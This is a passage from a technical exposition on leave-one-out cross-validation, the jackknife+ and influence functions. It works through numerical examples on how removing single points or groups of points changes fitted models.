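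$$\text{LO} = \frac1n\sum_i \phi\big(y_i, \hat y_{(i)}\big).$$

Leave-one-out cross-validation needs no refitting for linear regression with squared error, because the deletion formula gives every deleted residual as $e_i/(1-h_i)$. The sum of their squares is PRESS, the prediction sum of squares, which dates from a 1974 paper by Allen.

Comparing models by PRESS can reverse a choice based on their squared residuals. In the five-point regression with one observation at $x = 10$, the line's squared residuals add up to 2. Ignoring $x$ and predicting the mean response gives 10, so the line seems much better. But PRESS is 28.6 for the line and 15.6 for the mean. The point at $x = 10$ contributes 25 of the line's 28.6, because the line fitted to the other four points predicts it so badly. The line still does much better on the other four points, which contribute 3.6 to its PRESS and 9.4 to the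 mean's.

### Approximate leave-one-out

Most models have no such exact formula, and fitting them $n$ times may take too long. The usual compromise is K-fold cross-validation, which divides the data into a few parts, often five or ten, and leaves out one part at a time. This can overestimate the prediction error when there are about as many predictors as observations, because with five folds each model is fitted to four-fifths of the data and may be noticeably worse than one fitted to all of it. Rahnama Rad and Maleki (2018), in *A scalable estimate of the out-of-sample prediction error via approximate leave-one-out*, simulated a regression with 250 observations and 1,000 predictors. K-fold cross-validation overestimated the error, though using more folds reduced the bias, and leave-one-out had the smallest bias.

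They then approximated leave-one-out from a single fit. Their method covers models that minimise a loss plus a penalty on large coefficients. It starts from the coefficients $\hat\beta$ fitted to all the data and takes one Newton step towards the fit without point $i$. A Newton step replaces the function being minimised with a quadratic that has the same slope and curvature at the starting point, then jumps to the quadratic's minimum. Let $z_i = x_i^\top\hat\beta$ be the weighted sum of predictors from which the model makes its prediction. The approximate value without point $i$ is

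$$\tilde z_{(i)} = z_i + \frac{\ell_i'}{\ell_i''}\cdot\frac{H_{ii}}{1-H_{ii}},$$

where $\ell_i'$ and $\ell_i''$ are the first and second derivatives of the point's loss with respect to $z_i$. $H$ is a version of the hat matrix that takes account of the penalty and the curvature of the loss. With squared error and no penalty, $\ell_i'/\ell_i''$ is $-e_i$, and the formula gives the exact deleted residual.

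The formula needs second derivatives, which the lasso lacks. The lasso penalises the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients and sets many of them to exactly zero. Rahnama Rad and Maleki replaced this penalty with a smooth one and took the limit as the smoothing went to zero. This gives the same formula, with $H$ computed only from the predictors with nonzero coefficients.

In the largest example, a model of recordings from a rat's neurons with 3,133 observations and 10,000 predictors, approximate leave-one-out took 7 seconds. Exact leave-one-out took 60,428 seconds, or nearly 17 hours, and gave almost the same error curve. The approximation was less accurate when the penalty was very weak, especially with more predictors than observations, but the best penalties were usually much stronger than that.

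Rahnama Rad and Maleki also proved that the gap between approximate and exact leave-one-out shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt n$, even if the number of predictors grows in proportion to $n$. *Error bounds in estimating the out-of-sample prediction error using leave-one-out cross validation* (2020) supports exact leave-one-out as an estimate of prediction error in this setting. The proof for the approximation assumes, among other things, that the penalised loss is sufficiently curved everywhere between the full fit and the leave-one-out fit. In *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions*, Rubinstein and Hopkins (2026) object that the proof gives no reason to expect this curvature, and that nobody knows where the leave-one-out fit lies without computing it. Their own guarantee requires curvature only near the end of the Newton step, which one can locate without refitting.

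### Prediction intervals: the jackknife+

Leave-one-out residuals can also give a range for a single new response. The plain jackknife interval takes the prediction from the full fit and adds and subtracts a high quantile of the absolute leave-one-out residuals. This interval ignores how much the prediction changes when a point is removed. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *Predictive inference with the jackknife+*, accounted for this change by centring each residual on the prediction from its own leave-one-out fit.

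The table shows the calculation for a sixth number from the same source as 2, 4, 4, 5 and 15, using the mean as the prediction.

| Removed | Mean without it | Absolute residual | Mean minus residual | Mean plus residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 5 | 2 | 12 |
| 4 | 6.5 | 2.5 | 4 | 9 |
| 4 | 6.5 | 2.5 | 4 | 9 |
| 5 | 6.25 | 1.25 | 5 | 7.5 |
| 15 | 3.75 | 11.25 | −7.5 | 15 |

For a target coverage of $1-\alpha$, the lower end of the interval is the $\lfloor\alpha(n+1)\rfloor$-th smallest number in the fourth column, where the brackets mean rounding down. The upper end is the $\lceil(1-\alpha)(n+1)\rceil$-th smallest number in the fifth column, where the brackets mean rounding up. With a target of two-thirds, these are the second and fourth smallest, so the interval runs from 2 to 12, compared with 1 to 11 for the plain jackknife.

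The jackknife+ interval contains the new response with probability at least $1-2\alpha$, so a nominal 90% interval has at least 80% coverage. This guarantee holds for any distribution and any fitting method that ignores the order of the data, as long as the old and new points are exchangeable, meaning every ordering of them is equally likely.

The proof treats the $n+1$ points, including the new one, as players in a tournament. For each pair, fit the model without both points and give the win to the point with the larger residual. Call a point strange if it wins at least $(1-\alpha)(n+1)$ of its games. A strange point can lose to at most $\alpha(n+1)-1$ others, yet every game between two strange points has a loser. If there are $s$ strange points, they play $s(s-1)/2$ games among themselves, so

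$$\frac{s(s-1)}{2} \le s\,\big(\alpha(n+1)-1\big),$$

which makes $s$ less than $2\alpha(n+1)$. The new point is as likely to be strange as any other, so its probability of being strange is below $2\alpha$, and the interval can miss only when it is.

Barber and colleagues constructed cases in which the jackknife+'s coverage falls almost to $1-2\alpha$, so the factor of 2 in its guarantee can't be removed without further assumptions. The plain jackknife has no such guarantee, and its coverage can be zero. Coverage is typically much better than in these worst cases. In simulated regressions with 100 observations and a 90% target, the jackknife and jackknife+ agreed closely when there were far fewer than 100 predictors. With 100 predictors, least squares became so unstable that the plain jackknife covered only about half the new responses, while the jackknife+ still covered about 90%.

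The guarantee is an average over possible training sets as well as new points. *PRESCCO* (2026), which applies the method to medical data, notes that coverage for a particular training set can be arbitrarily low unless the fitting method is stable. The jackknife+ also needs $n$ fits. A K-fold version, CV+, needs only K fits. It lowers the guarantee by at most $\sqrt{2/n}$ and usually gives somewhat wider intervals. Split conformal prediction fits the model once, on part of the data, and takes residuals from the rest. It guarantees the full $1-\alpha$, but its intervals can be considerably wider because the model is fitted to less data.

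### How uncertain an estimate is, and which point moved it

The jackknife standard error combines all the leave-one-out effects into one number, so it cannot show which point caused the most change. The lists 1, 2, 4, 11, 12 and 2, 4, 4, 5, 15 have the same mean and the same standard error, 2.30. Deleting any one point from the first list moves the mean by at most 1.5, but deleting the 15 from the second moves it by 2.25. In the law-school data, one school accounts for about 63% of the sum of squares used to compute the correlation's standard error. Deleting that school raises the correlation from 0.776 to 0.893.

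The standard error of a mean also shrinks more slowly than the effect of deleting a typical point, roughly as $1/\sqrt n$ rather than $1/n$. With 10,000 observations, deleting a typical point moves the mean by about a hundredth of its standard error, so an estimate can be quite uncertain even though no single point has much effect on it.

A standard error also depends on how the data arose. The figure of 2.30 is based on the assumption that the 15 is one of many values the population might have produced. If someone typed 15 by mistake, that figure is misleading, but the mean of the other four numbers is still 3.75.

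## Estimating a removal from a derivative: the influence function

For models without an exact deletion formula, the influence function can approximate the result of refitting without a given data point. It is the rate at which a fitted quantity changes with that point's weight, and extrapolating this rate to full removal gives the estimate. *Rescaled Influence Functions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) credits the idea to the statisticians Hampel, who used it to study how far stray values can distort an estimate, and Jaeckel, who used it to get standard errors.

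### A stray value in the mean and in the median

Hampel (1973), in *Robust Estimation*, reckoned that 5 to 10% of the values in a typical dataset are wrong, through misplaced decimal points, copying errors and the like. He therefore wanted to know how an estimate responds to a single value $x$. Let $T(F)$ be the estimate that a rule $T$ gives for data with distribution $F$, and let $\delta_x$ be the distribution that puts everything at $x$. Mixing a small share $\varepsilon$ of $\delta_x$ into $F$ and taking the limit gives what he called the influence curve:

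$$\mathrm{IC}(x) = \lim_{\varepsilon\to 0}\frac{T\big((1-\varepsilon)F+\varepsilon\delta_x\big)-T(F)}{\varepsilon}.$$

Hampel developed the theory further in *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation* (1974), treating the curve as essentially the first derivative of the estimator.

If $F$ has mean $\mu$, the mixture has mean $(1-\varepsilon)\mu+\varepsilon x$, so the influence of $x$ on the mean is $x-\mu$, which has no upper limit. The influence on the median is bounded, as *Estimates Viewed as Functionals*, a set of lecture notes from the University of British Columbia, shows for a standard normal distribution. If $x$ is positive, half of the mixture must lie below its median $M$, so $(1-\varepsilon)\Phi(M) = 1/2$, where $\Phi(M)$ is the share of the normal distribution below $M$. Differentiating at $\varepsilon = 0$ gives an influence of $1/(2\varphi(0))$, or about 1.25, where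 $\varphi(0)$ is the height of the normal curve at its centre. This is the same for every positive $x$, whether 5 or 5 million. Any negative $x$ has an influence of about −1.25.

One of Hampel's examples is a set of ten differences between the effects of two sleeping drugs. Nine of them lie between 0 and 2.4, and the tenth is 4.6. The mean is 1.58 and the median is 1.30. Removing the 4.6 lowers the mean to 1.24 and does not change the median. If someone had typed 46 instead of 4.6, the mean would have been 5.72 and the median would still have been 1.30.

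Removing one of $n$ points is the same as setting $\varepsilon$ to $-1/(n-1)$, which takes out the point's share and scales up the rest. The leave-one-out effect is therefore the change in the estimate as $\varepsilon$ moves a short distance from 0, and the influence curve gives the slope at $\varepsilon = 0$. The mean changes linearly with $\varepsilon$, so multiplying the slope by $-1/(n-1)$ gives the exact effect, such as −2.25 for removing the 15 from 2, 4, 4, 5, 15.

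The same calculation fails for the median of those five numbers. Reducing the weight of the 2 leaves the median at 4 until the weight reaches zero, when the median jumps to 4.5. The derivative is therefore zero, but the leave-one-out effect is 0.5. The influence of 1.25 applies to a normal population, where the median changes smoothly, and not to a short list of numbers.

Jaeckel's infinitesimal jackknife uses the same derivatives to estimate a standard error. For large samples, the variance of an estimate is roughly the average squared influence divided by $n$. The squared influences of the five numbers on their mean add up to 106, so the estimated variance is 106/25 = 4.24. The bootstrap gives the same figure, and the ordinary jackknife gives 5.3. Researchers now also use "infinitesimal jackknife" for the estimate of the refitted model, which makes the term another name for the influence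 function.

### Differentiating the condition for a minimum

For a model fitted by minimising a loss, the derivative has a general formula. Let $\ell_j(\theta)$ be the loss on point $j$. Give point $i$ a weight $w$, leave every other weight at 1, and call the resulting parameters

$$\hat\theta(w) = \arg\min_\theta\Big[\sum_{j\neq i}\ell_j(\theta)+w\,\ell_i(\theta)\Big].$$

A weight of 1 gives the original fit, and a weight of 0 gives the fit without the point. If the training has reached a minimum, the gradient there is zero:

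$$\sum_{j\neq i}\nabla\ell_j(\hat\theta(w))+w\,\nabla\ell_i(\hat\theta(w)) = 0.$$

This equation holds at every $w$, so its derivative with respect to $w$ is also zero. Taking that derivative requires a loss with second derivatives. The parameters depend on $w$, so the chain rule brings in the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. $H$ stands for the Hessian from here on, and no longer for the hat matrix. With $g_i$ for the gradient of point $i$'s loss at the original fit, the result at $w = 1$ is

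$$H\,\frac{d\hat\theta}{dw}+g_i = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{d\hat\theta}{dw} = -H^{-1}g_i.$$

The last step needs an invertible Hessian. Koh and Liang assume that the loss curves upwards in every direction, which guarantees an inverse and means that the minimum moves smoothly when $w$ changes slightly. Mlodozeniec and colleagues require that the loss has a single minimum and that training finds it.

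Removing the point lowers $w$ by 1. If the derivative stays roughly constant all the way down,

$$\hat\theta_{-i}-\hat\theta \approx H^{-1}g_i.$$

The gradients of all the points sum to zero at the original fit, so without point $i$ the rest sum to $-g_i$. This is the gradient of the remaining loss, which the parameters start to descend once point $i$ is removed. The inverse Hessian converts this gradient into a distance, which is longer in directions where the loss curves less.

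For the list 2, 4, 4, 5, 15 with squared error, the gradient of the loss on the 15 is −18. Each squared error has a second derivative of 2, so the Hessian is 10 and the estimated effect on the mean is −1.8. The true effect is −2.25. Hampel's version was exact because it increases the weights of the other four numbers as the weight of the 15 falls, whereas here their weights stay at 1.

To estimate the effect on a measurement $m$, apply the chain rule:

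$$\Delta_i \approx \nabla m(\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}g_i.$$

This adds another assumption, that the measurement follows a straight line over the distance the parameters move. For the squared error on a test value of 5, the slope at $\hat\theta = 6$ is 2, so the estimated effect of removing the 15 is 2 × (−1.8) = −3.6. The loss cannot fall that far, because it starts at 1 and a squared error is never negative. The true effect is +0.5625, since the guess moves past 5 and lands farther away on the other side. Removing the 5 moves the guess much less, and the estimated effect of 0.4 is closer to the true effect, which is also 0.5625.

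Removing one point from a large dataset usually changes the parameters very little. Koh and Liang tested the estimate on logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of predictors into the probability of a class. Their model had 7,840 parameters and learned to recognise handwritten digits from 55,000 images. For the 500 images with the largest estimated influence on one misclassified test image, the predicted changes in loss closely matched those from retraining.

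They also examined what the inverse Hessian contributes, using a model that distinguishes 1s from 7s. When they left it out, every training image of a 7 appeared to help with a test image of a 7, and every image of a 1 appeared to hurt. Pixel values are never negative, so the overlap between two images is never negative either, and without the Hessian the sign of the estimate depends only on whether their labels match. With the Hessian included, they found many harmful images with the same label as the test image.

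The loss of a support vector machine, a type of classifier, consists of two straight pieces that meet at a corner, so it violates the assumption that the loss has second derivatives. The second derivative is zero on each piece, so it doesn't show how close a training point is to the corner. Koh and Liang found that the formula greatly overestimated the effects of removal. When they rounded the corner slightly for the influence calculation only, the estimates had a correlation of 0.95 with the results of retraining the original model. Neural networks usually violate several of the assumptions.

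### The derivative on the five-point regression

The regression with $x$ = 1, 2, 3, 4, 10 has an exact answer for comparison. With half the squared error as the loss, the gradient of point $i$ is $-e_i x_i$ and the Hessian is $X^\top X$. The influence estimate is then

$$-(X^\top X)^{-1}x_i\,e_i,$$

which is the exact deletion formula without its division by $1-h_i$.

| Removed | Leverage | Estimated change in slope | True change in slope |
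|---|---|---|---|
| $x = 1$ | 0.38 | −0.048 | −0.077 |
| $x = 2$ | 0.28 | −0.008 | −0.011 |
| $x = 3$ | 0.22 | +0.008 | +0.010 |
| $x = 4$ | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| $x = 10$ | 0.92 | +0.048 | +0.600 |

The estimate for the last point is only 8% of the true change, because $1-h_i$ is 0.08. The derivative also ranks the points incorrectly, giving those at $x = 1$ and $x = 10$ equal influence even though removing the point at $x = 10$ changes the slope almost eight times as much.

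When the last point is added to the other four, the derivative overestimates the change in slope instead of underestimating it. The four points lie on a line with slope 1, which predicts 10 at $x = 10$, so the new point has a residual of −5. Its $x$ is 7.5 above the mean $x$ of the other four, and their squared distances from that mean add up to 5. The derivative therefore predicts a change of (7.5/5) × (−5) = −7.5 in the slope, but the true change is −0.6. This estimate is 12.5 times too large, the same factor by which the derivative underestimates the effect of removing the point.

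Both errors come from one curve. If the last point has weight $w$ and the others have weight 1, the slope of the fitted line is

$$b(w) = 1-\frac{7.5\,w}{1+11.5\,w}.$$

The 11.5 is $h/(1-h)$, with $h$ = 0.92. Halving the point's weight raises the slope only from 0.40 to 0.44, and cutting the weight to a tenth raises it to 0.65. Removing the last tenth raises it to 1. The derivative of $b$ is −0.048 at full weight and −7.5 at zero weight, so the tangent line at either end is far from the true slope at the other.

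A high-leverage point supplies most of the curvature that limits how far the fitted line moves. Removing the point here reduces the sum of squared distances from the mean of $x$ from 50 to 5, but the derivative at full weight uses the curvature with the point still included. Hampel similarly noted that an observation's influence in regression depends on both its residual and what he called its "influence of position".

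The effect of changing a value is easier to predict than the effect of removing a point. Koh and Liang estimate the effect of altering a point by shifting weight from the old version to the new one, which gives $H^{-1}(g_{\text{old}}-g_{\text{new}})$. Suppose the response at $x = 10$ should have been 10 instead of 5. The gradients for the slope, measured about the mean of $x$, are 6 × 0.4 and 6 × (−4.6). Their difference is 30, and dividing by 50 gives a change in slope of 0.6. This estimate is exact because correcting a response doesn't change the Hessian. The line shifts as much as it did before, so the error in the removal estimate must come from the change in curvature.

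Leverage is small in most regressions with few coefficients and many observations. With two coefficients and 1,000 observations, the average leverage is 0.002, and the influence estimate for a point of average leverage is 0.2% smaller than the actual change from removing it.

### One Newton step

The estimate improves if one updates the Hessian as well. Let $H_{-i}$ be the Hessian without point $i$'s contribution, still computed at the original parameters. One Newton step towards the minimum of the remaining loss gives

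$$\hat\theta_{-i}-\hat\theta \approx H_{-i}^{-1}g_i.$$

For the last regression point, the slope estimate becomes (7.5/5) × 0.4 = 0.6 instead of (6/50) × 0.4 = 0.048. This estimate is exact because the squared error of a linear model is a quadratic function of the coefficients, and one Newton step reaches the minimum of a quadratic. Rubinstein and Hopkins trace the method to Pregibon, who observed in 1981 that it was remarkably accurate for logistic regression.

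With logistic regression, the Newton step is no longer exact. Suppose two of ten patients recover and the model has only an intercept, the log-odds of recovery. The fitted value is ln(2/8) = −1.386. Without one of the two who recovered, it is ln(1/8) = −2.079, so the true change is −0.693. That patient's gradient is 0.2 − 1 = −0.8, and each patient contributes 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 to the Hessian. The influence function gives −0.8/1.6 = −0.5. The Newton step gives −0.8/1.44 = −0.556, which is closer but still too small, because each patient's contribution to the curvature also falls as the predicted probability moves away from one half. A second Newton step, with the curvature recomputed, brings the total to −0.686.

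The improvement takes more computing time. For a model with $d$ parameters, inverting the Hessian takes on the order of $d^3$ operations, while multiplying a stored inverse by a gradient takes about $d^2$. To remove each of $n$ points in turn, the influence function needs one inversion and the Newton method needs $n$, as *Approximate Cross-validation* (2020) points out. The influence function also needs only one inversion when whole folds of data are removed at once, which made it attractive for the models in *Approximate Cross-Validation for Structured Models* (2020).

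Logistic regression has a shortcut for single points. Its predictions depend on one weighted sum of the predictors, so each point contributes a rank-one matrix to the Hessian. *Approximate Cross-Validation with Low-Rank Data in High Dimensions* (2020) uses the Sherman–Morrison formula to obtain the new inverse from the old one, as in the deletion formula for linear regression. The Newton step is then the influence estimate divided by $1-h_i$, where

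$$h_i = \hat p_i(1-\hat p_i)\,x_i^\top H^{-1}x_i$$

is a version of leverage and $\hat p_i$ is the predicted probability. In the example with ten patients, $h_i$ is 0.16/1.6 = 0.1, and −0.5/0.9 is −0.556 again. The shortcut doesn't extend to every set of points one might remove together. Each set has its own Hessian, and even 100 points have more than 17 trillion subsets of size ten.

### Error rates for logistic regression

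For a long time, the influence function was more accurate in experiments than proofs could guarantee. The usual proofs assume that the curvature of the loss stays above some positive minimum. Logistic regression violates this assumption, because its curvature falls exponentially towards zero as the parameters grow and the predictions approach 0 or 1. Adding a penalty of strength $\lambda$ on large parameters keeps the curvature above a minimum, but the bound on the error then contains $1/\lambda^3$. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2026) point out that the penalties that give the best predictions are small, around $d/n$. With such a penalty, the bound grows as the dataset grows, even though the actual error shrinks.

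Their own proof needs curvature only near the end of the Newton step. If the Hessian changes little along the step, the loss on the remaining data has only a small gradient at the end. With enough curvature around that point, the loss soon starts to rise in every direction away from it, so a minimum must lie close by. When the loss is convex, that minimum is the refitted model.

They then calculated error rates for a simple case. The $n$ observations are independent, the $d$ features follow a standard normal distribution, and the best possible parameters have a fixed overall size. Both $d$ and the number of removed points, $k$, are much smaller than $\sqrt n$. The table gives $n^2$ times the distance between parameter estimates, up to constants and logarithmic factors.

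| Removed points | Newton step to true refit | Influence function to Newton step |
|---|---|---|
| $k$ at random, on average | $kd$ | $k^{3/2}d^{1/2}+k^{1/2}d^{3/2}$ |
| The worst $k$ | $k^2+kd$ | $k^2+k^{1/2}d^{3/2}$ |

The Newton step is clearly more accurate than the influence function where the last column is much larger than the one before it, because nearly all of the influence function's error is then its distance from the Newton step. This happens whenever there are many more parameters than removed points. For a single point, the Newton error is about $d/n^2$ and the influence function's error is about $\sqrt d$ times as large. When $k$ is much larger than $d$, the Newton step is also more accurate for random removals, but it may not be for the worst removals, because $k^2$ then dominates both columns.

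These errors are small compared with the effects themselves. A single removal moves the parameters by about $\sqrt d/n$, because a typical gradient has length $\sqrt d$ and the curvature is about $n$. The relative error of the influence function is about $d/n$, which is also the average leverage, and that of the Newton step is about $\sqrt d/n$. With a million observations and 100 parameters, these relative errors are roughly one part in 10,000 and one part in 100,000, so the Newton step's extra accuracy is rarely worth the extra computation.

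The choice matters more when $d$ is closer to $n$, a case the theorem does not cover. Rubinstein and Hopkins expect no abrupt change beyond the theorem's limits, and they expect much the same rates to hold for random removals. In one of their simulations, with 65,536 observations and 512 parameters (twice the square root of $n$), the Newton step was still substantially more accurate than the influence function.

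### Rescaled influence functions

Influence estimates add up: the estimate for a set of points is the sum of the estimates for its members. To look for the ten points whose joint removal would change a measurement most, one can therefore sort the individual scores and take the top ten. Newton steps lack this property. In their 2025 paper, Rubinstein and Hopkins proposed a compromise, the rescaled influence function, which takes a separate Newton step for each point and adds the results. For a set $S$ the three estimates of the parameter change are

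$$\underbrace{\sum_{i\in S}H^{-1}g_i}_{\text{influence function}},\qquad \underbrace{\sum_{i\in S}H_{-i}^{-1}g_i}_{\text{rescaled}},\qquad \underbrace{H_{-S}^{-1}\sum_{i\in S}g_i}_{\text{Newton step}}.$$

Suppose we remove both $x = 1$ and $x = 10$ from the five-point regression. The influence estimates are −0.048 and +0.048, so their sum predicts no change in the slope. The rescaled estimates are −0.077 and +0.6, which sum to 0.523. The remaining three points lie on a line with slope 1, so the true change is 0.6, which the Newton step gives exactly.

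For logistic regression, rescaling only requires dividing each influence estimate by $1-h_i$, so it adds almost nothing to the computing time. Rubinstein and Hopkins tested rescaling on five classification tasks with images, emails and sound recordings. They removed between 0.1% and 5% of the training points, some at random and some in clusters of similar points, and compared the estimates with refitted models. The rescaled estimates nearly always agreed with the Newton step and were close to the refitted results, although they were less accurate on the sound recordings. The plain influence function usually underestimated the changes.

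The gap depended on how much curvature each point supplied. On film reviews with 512 features, the two estimates were similar when there were far more reviews than features, and the plain estimate became less accurate as the number of reviews fell. On 1,800 pictures of dogs and fish with 2,048 features, the plain estimate was accurate only under a strong penalty. A penalty lowers every point's leverage because it adds curvature that remains no matter which points are removed.

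These results help explain why, in earlier work, influence functions understated effects but still ranked sets of points quite well. If all points have similar leverage, leaving out the division by $1-h_i$ shrinks every score by about the same factor, so the sizes are wrong but the order is right. If leverages differ, the order can be wrong too. On pictures of cats and dogs, the plain estimates did not rank the removed sets correctly, while the rescaled ones remained accurate.

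Rescaling also has stronger guarantees. In *A Swiss Army Infinitesimal Jackknife*, Giordano, Stephenson and colleagues (2018) proved finite-sample error bounds for the plain influence function under a few checkable assumptions. Rubinstein and Hopkins worked out what those bounds imply for linear regression with normally distributed features. The bounds apply when $k$ is at most about $n/d^2$, while the rescaled estimate stays close to the Newton step as long as $k$ is well below $n/\sqrt d$. For 10,000 observations and 100 features, these limits are about 1 and 1,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. The plain estimate may still be more accurate than its bounds guarantee.

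Rescaling accounts for the curvature lost by removing each point on its own, but not for the curvature lost with the other removed points. Removing $k$ random points shrinks the Hessian to about $(n-k)/n$ of its former size, so in 2026 Rubinstein and Hopkins multiplied the rescaled sum by $n/(n-k)$. For a fixed $k$, the corrected estimate is still a sum of per-point terms. In their logistic model, its distance from the Newton step is about $kd/n^2$ for random sets, the same order as the Newton step's own error. In experiments with simulated data and film reviews, it was about as accurate as the Newton step and clearly better than rescaling alone, especially for large removals. For the worst sets, the error from rescaling alone is already of no higher order than the Newton step's.

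Every version still requires the inverse of a $d \times d$ matrix. In the dog and fish example, that matrix has about 4 million entries. For a network with a billion parameters, it would have $10^{18}$, too many to store, so applying the formula to such a network requires approximating the inverse as well.

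## When the effect belongs to a group of points

A data point can have almost no effect when removed alone and a large effect when removed together with others. Suppose someone enters the last observation of the five-point regression twice, so that $x$ = 1, 2, 3, 4, 10, 10 and $y$ = 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 5. The slope is now 0.375. Removing one copy raises it to 0.4, and removing both raises it to 1.

Once the point at $x = 10$ has a duplicate, the single-point diagnostics no longer flag it. Its Cook's distance was 17.25, but each copy now has a Cook's distance of 0.07, while the point at $x = 1$ has 0.61. Each copy's leverage is 0.48, below the usual cut-off of 0.67. Removing one copy changes the fitted line little because the other copy is still there. Statisticians call this masking, which means that a point's effect is visible only after other points are removed.

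### Duplicates in any model

For a model that minimises a total loss, $k$ copies of a point are equivalent to one point with weight $k$. Removing one copy lowers the weight to $k-1$, so the leave-one-out effect doesn't measure how the model would change if the other copies were removed too. With ten copies of the last regression point, removing one changes the slope by 0.0006, while removing all ten changes it by 0.65.

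The same thing happens in other kinds of models. If a classifier labels each new case by its single nearest stored case, deleting one of two identical cases never changes a prediction, though deleting both may. A neural network processes the copies in different batches, but if one is removed, it still trains on the same content $k-1$ times. Near-duplicates, such as two lightly edited versions of a news story, can also mask each other.

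### Why scores add up and effects may not

A group's influence score is the sum of its members' scores, because the same vector, $\nabla m(\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}$, multiplies every point's gradient.

The true effects of removing single points may not add up to the effect of removing the group, because removing points also removes curvature. For linear regression, the exact change in the coefficients is the Newton step, $H_{-S}^{-1}\sum_{i\in S}g_i$, where $H_{-S}$ is the Hessian without the removed group $S$. Konrad and Kuschnig (2025) derive an equivalent formula in *Testing Most Influential Sets*. The sum has one term per removed point, but the inverse depends on the whole group. In the six-point regression, the squared distances of $x$ from its mean sum to 80 with all the points, 50 without one copy of the last point, and 5 without both copies.

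| Removed | New slope | True change | Sum of influence scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x = 4$ | 0.391 | +0.016 | +0.013 |
| One copy of $x = 10$ | 0.400 | +0.025 | +0.013 |
| $x = 4$ and one copy of $x = 10$ | 0.400 | +0.025 | +0.026 |
| Both copies of $x = 10$ | 1.000 | +0.625 | +0.026 |

The two pairs have the same summed score, but the true change is 25 times as large for one as for the other.

Effects can also fail to add up because the measurement is curved, as squared error is. In the list 2, 4, 4, 5, 15, removing the 2 raises the mean's squared error on a test value of 5 by 3, and removing the 15 raises it by 0.5625. Removing both lowers it by 0.556, because the two numbers pull the mean in opposite directions and the remaining three have a mean of 4.33, which is closer to 5 than the original mean of 6.

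### How well the sums work on real data

In *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) expected summed scores to be inaccurate for large groups of similar points. They fitted logistic regressions, with a penalty on large coefficients, to five datasets: hospital readmissions, spam emails, pictures of dogs and fish, handwritten digits, and texts about chemicals and diseases. For each dataset they built 1,700 groups, each containing 0.25% to 25% of the training points. Some groups were random, but most consisted of points that shared a feature value, lay close together or had high influence on the same test example. They then removed each group in turn and retrained the model.

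The summed scores ranked the groups well. Their rank correlation with the true effects was between 0.89 and 0.99, where 1 means the two orders match exactly. This held for the prediction on a test point, the loss on that point and the loss on the removed points. The predicted sizes were often badly wrong. The scores usually underestimated the effects, except for groups whose removal was predicted to lower the test loss.

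Koh and colleagues derived a formula for identical copies that helps explain both results. If each of $k$ copies has leverage $h$, or its equivalent in logistic regression, the Newton step for removing them all is the summed score divided by $1-kh$. For the two copies in the regression, $1-kh$ is 0.042, and 0.026/0.042 gives the exact change of 0.625. As with single points, leaving out the division makes the scores too small but keeps their order if the divisor is similar for all groups. The order can be wrong if some groups contain nearly all the data of their kind and others do not.

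Koh and colleagues constructed artificial data for which the summed score and the Newton step differed in sign. The high correlations therefore depend on some property of the real datasets that they could not identify. They left open whether the pattern holds for neural networks. In a test on sentence pairs written by paid crowdworkers, the summed scores for each worker's examples had correlations of 0.77 to 0.86 with the results of retraining. The number of examples a worker had written did not predict their influence.

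### Finding a small set that reverses a conclusion

Additive scores also make it practical to search for influential groups. In *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020) look for a small set of observations whose removal would reverse a study's conclusion. Trying every set would take too long. A dataset of 400 observations has more than a billion sets of four, which would take over 33 years to check at one second each. *Sensitivity of MCMC-based analyses to small-data removal* (2024) estimates that checking every way to remove up to 0.1% of 16,560 observations would take around $10^{48}$ years.

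Their method starts by expressing the conclusion as the sign of a quantity. If the conclusion is that an effect is positive, the quantity is the coefficient. If it is that the effect is significant, the quantity is the end of the confidence interval nearer zero. The software computes an influence score for every observation, sorts the scores, and adds them up, starting with the most damaging, until the total is large enough to reverse the sign. It then refits the model once without the chosen observations. If the refit reverses the conclusion, the study is certainly sensitive to that set, even if the scores were rough. If it does not, some other set might still reverse the conclusion.

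One example is a randomised trial of expanded access to microcredit in Mexico, with about 16,500 households. The estimated effect on business profit was −4.55 dollars per two weeks, adjusted for purchasing power, with a standard error of 5.88, so the trial found no clear effect. One household had a score of 4.95, and removing it raised the estimate by that amount, as predicted, to 0.40. Removing 15 households raised it to 7.03 with a standard error of 2.55, a statistically significant gain in profit.

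Highly significant results can also reverse when a small group of points is removed. In a study of a lottery for Medicaid, the US public health insurance for people on low incomes, coverage raised the share of people who reported that their health was not poor by an estimated 9.9 percentage points, more than five standard errors from zero. Removing 219 people, 0.94% of the sample, changed the estimate to −3.0 points, which was also statistically significant.

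Masking can make this search fail. In the six-point regression, the point at $x = 4$ has the same influence score as each copy of the last point. Someone looking for the two points whose removal raises the slope most could therefore pick $x = 4$ and one copy, and get 0.4 instead of 1. Recomputing the effects after each removal solves the problem here, because the second copy has an effect of 0.6 once the first is removed. But this greedy search can also fail. *Finding Most Influential Sets* (Konrad and Kuschnig, 2026) shows five points where the most influential single point is not in the most influential set of three. A greedy search picks that point first and can never drop it, so it cannot find that set.

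Their own method finds the best set of $k$ points for a single coefficient without trying them all. For the slope, let $w_i = -(x_i-\bar x)e_i$ and $c_i = (x_i-\bar x)^2$. With $\bar x$ held fixed, removing $S$ raises the slope by

$$\frac{\sum_{i\in S}w_i}{\sum_{\text{all } i}c_i-\sum_{i\in S}c_i}.$$

The algorithm guesses the largest possible ratio, $\eta$, takes the $k$ points with the highest $w_i+\eta c_i$, and uses the ratio for that set as the next guess. The term $\eta c_i$ accounts for the curvature that would be lost by removing point $i$. The algorithm stops when the set no longer changes. Starting from $\eta = 0$, it might pick $x = 4$ and one copy of $x = 10$, which gives a ratio of 0.039. In the next round each copy scores 2.01 and $x = 4$ scores 1.08, so the algorithm switches to the two copies and stays there. The guarantee applies to the ratio computed while holding fixed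 the mean and the adjustments for any other predictors, so getting the true slope of 1 still requires a final refit.

### What such sensitivity implies

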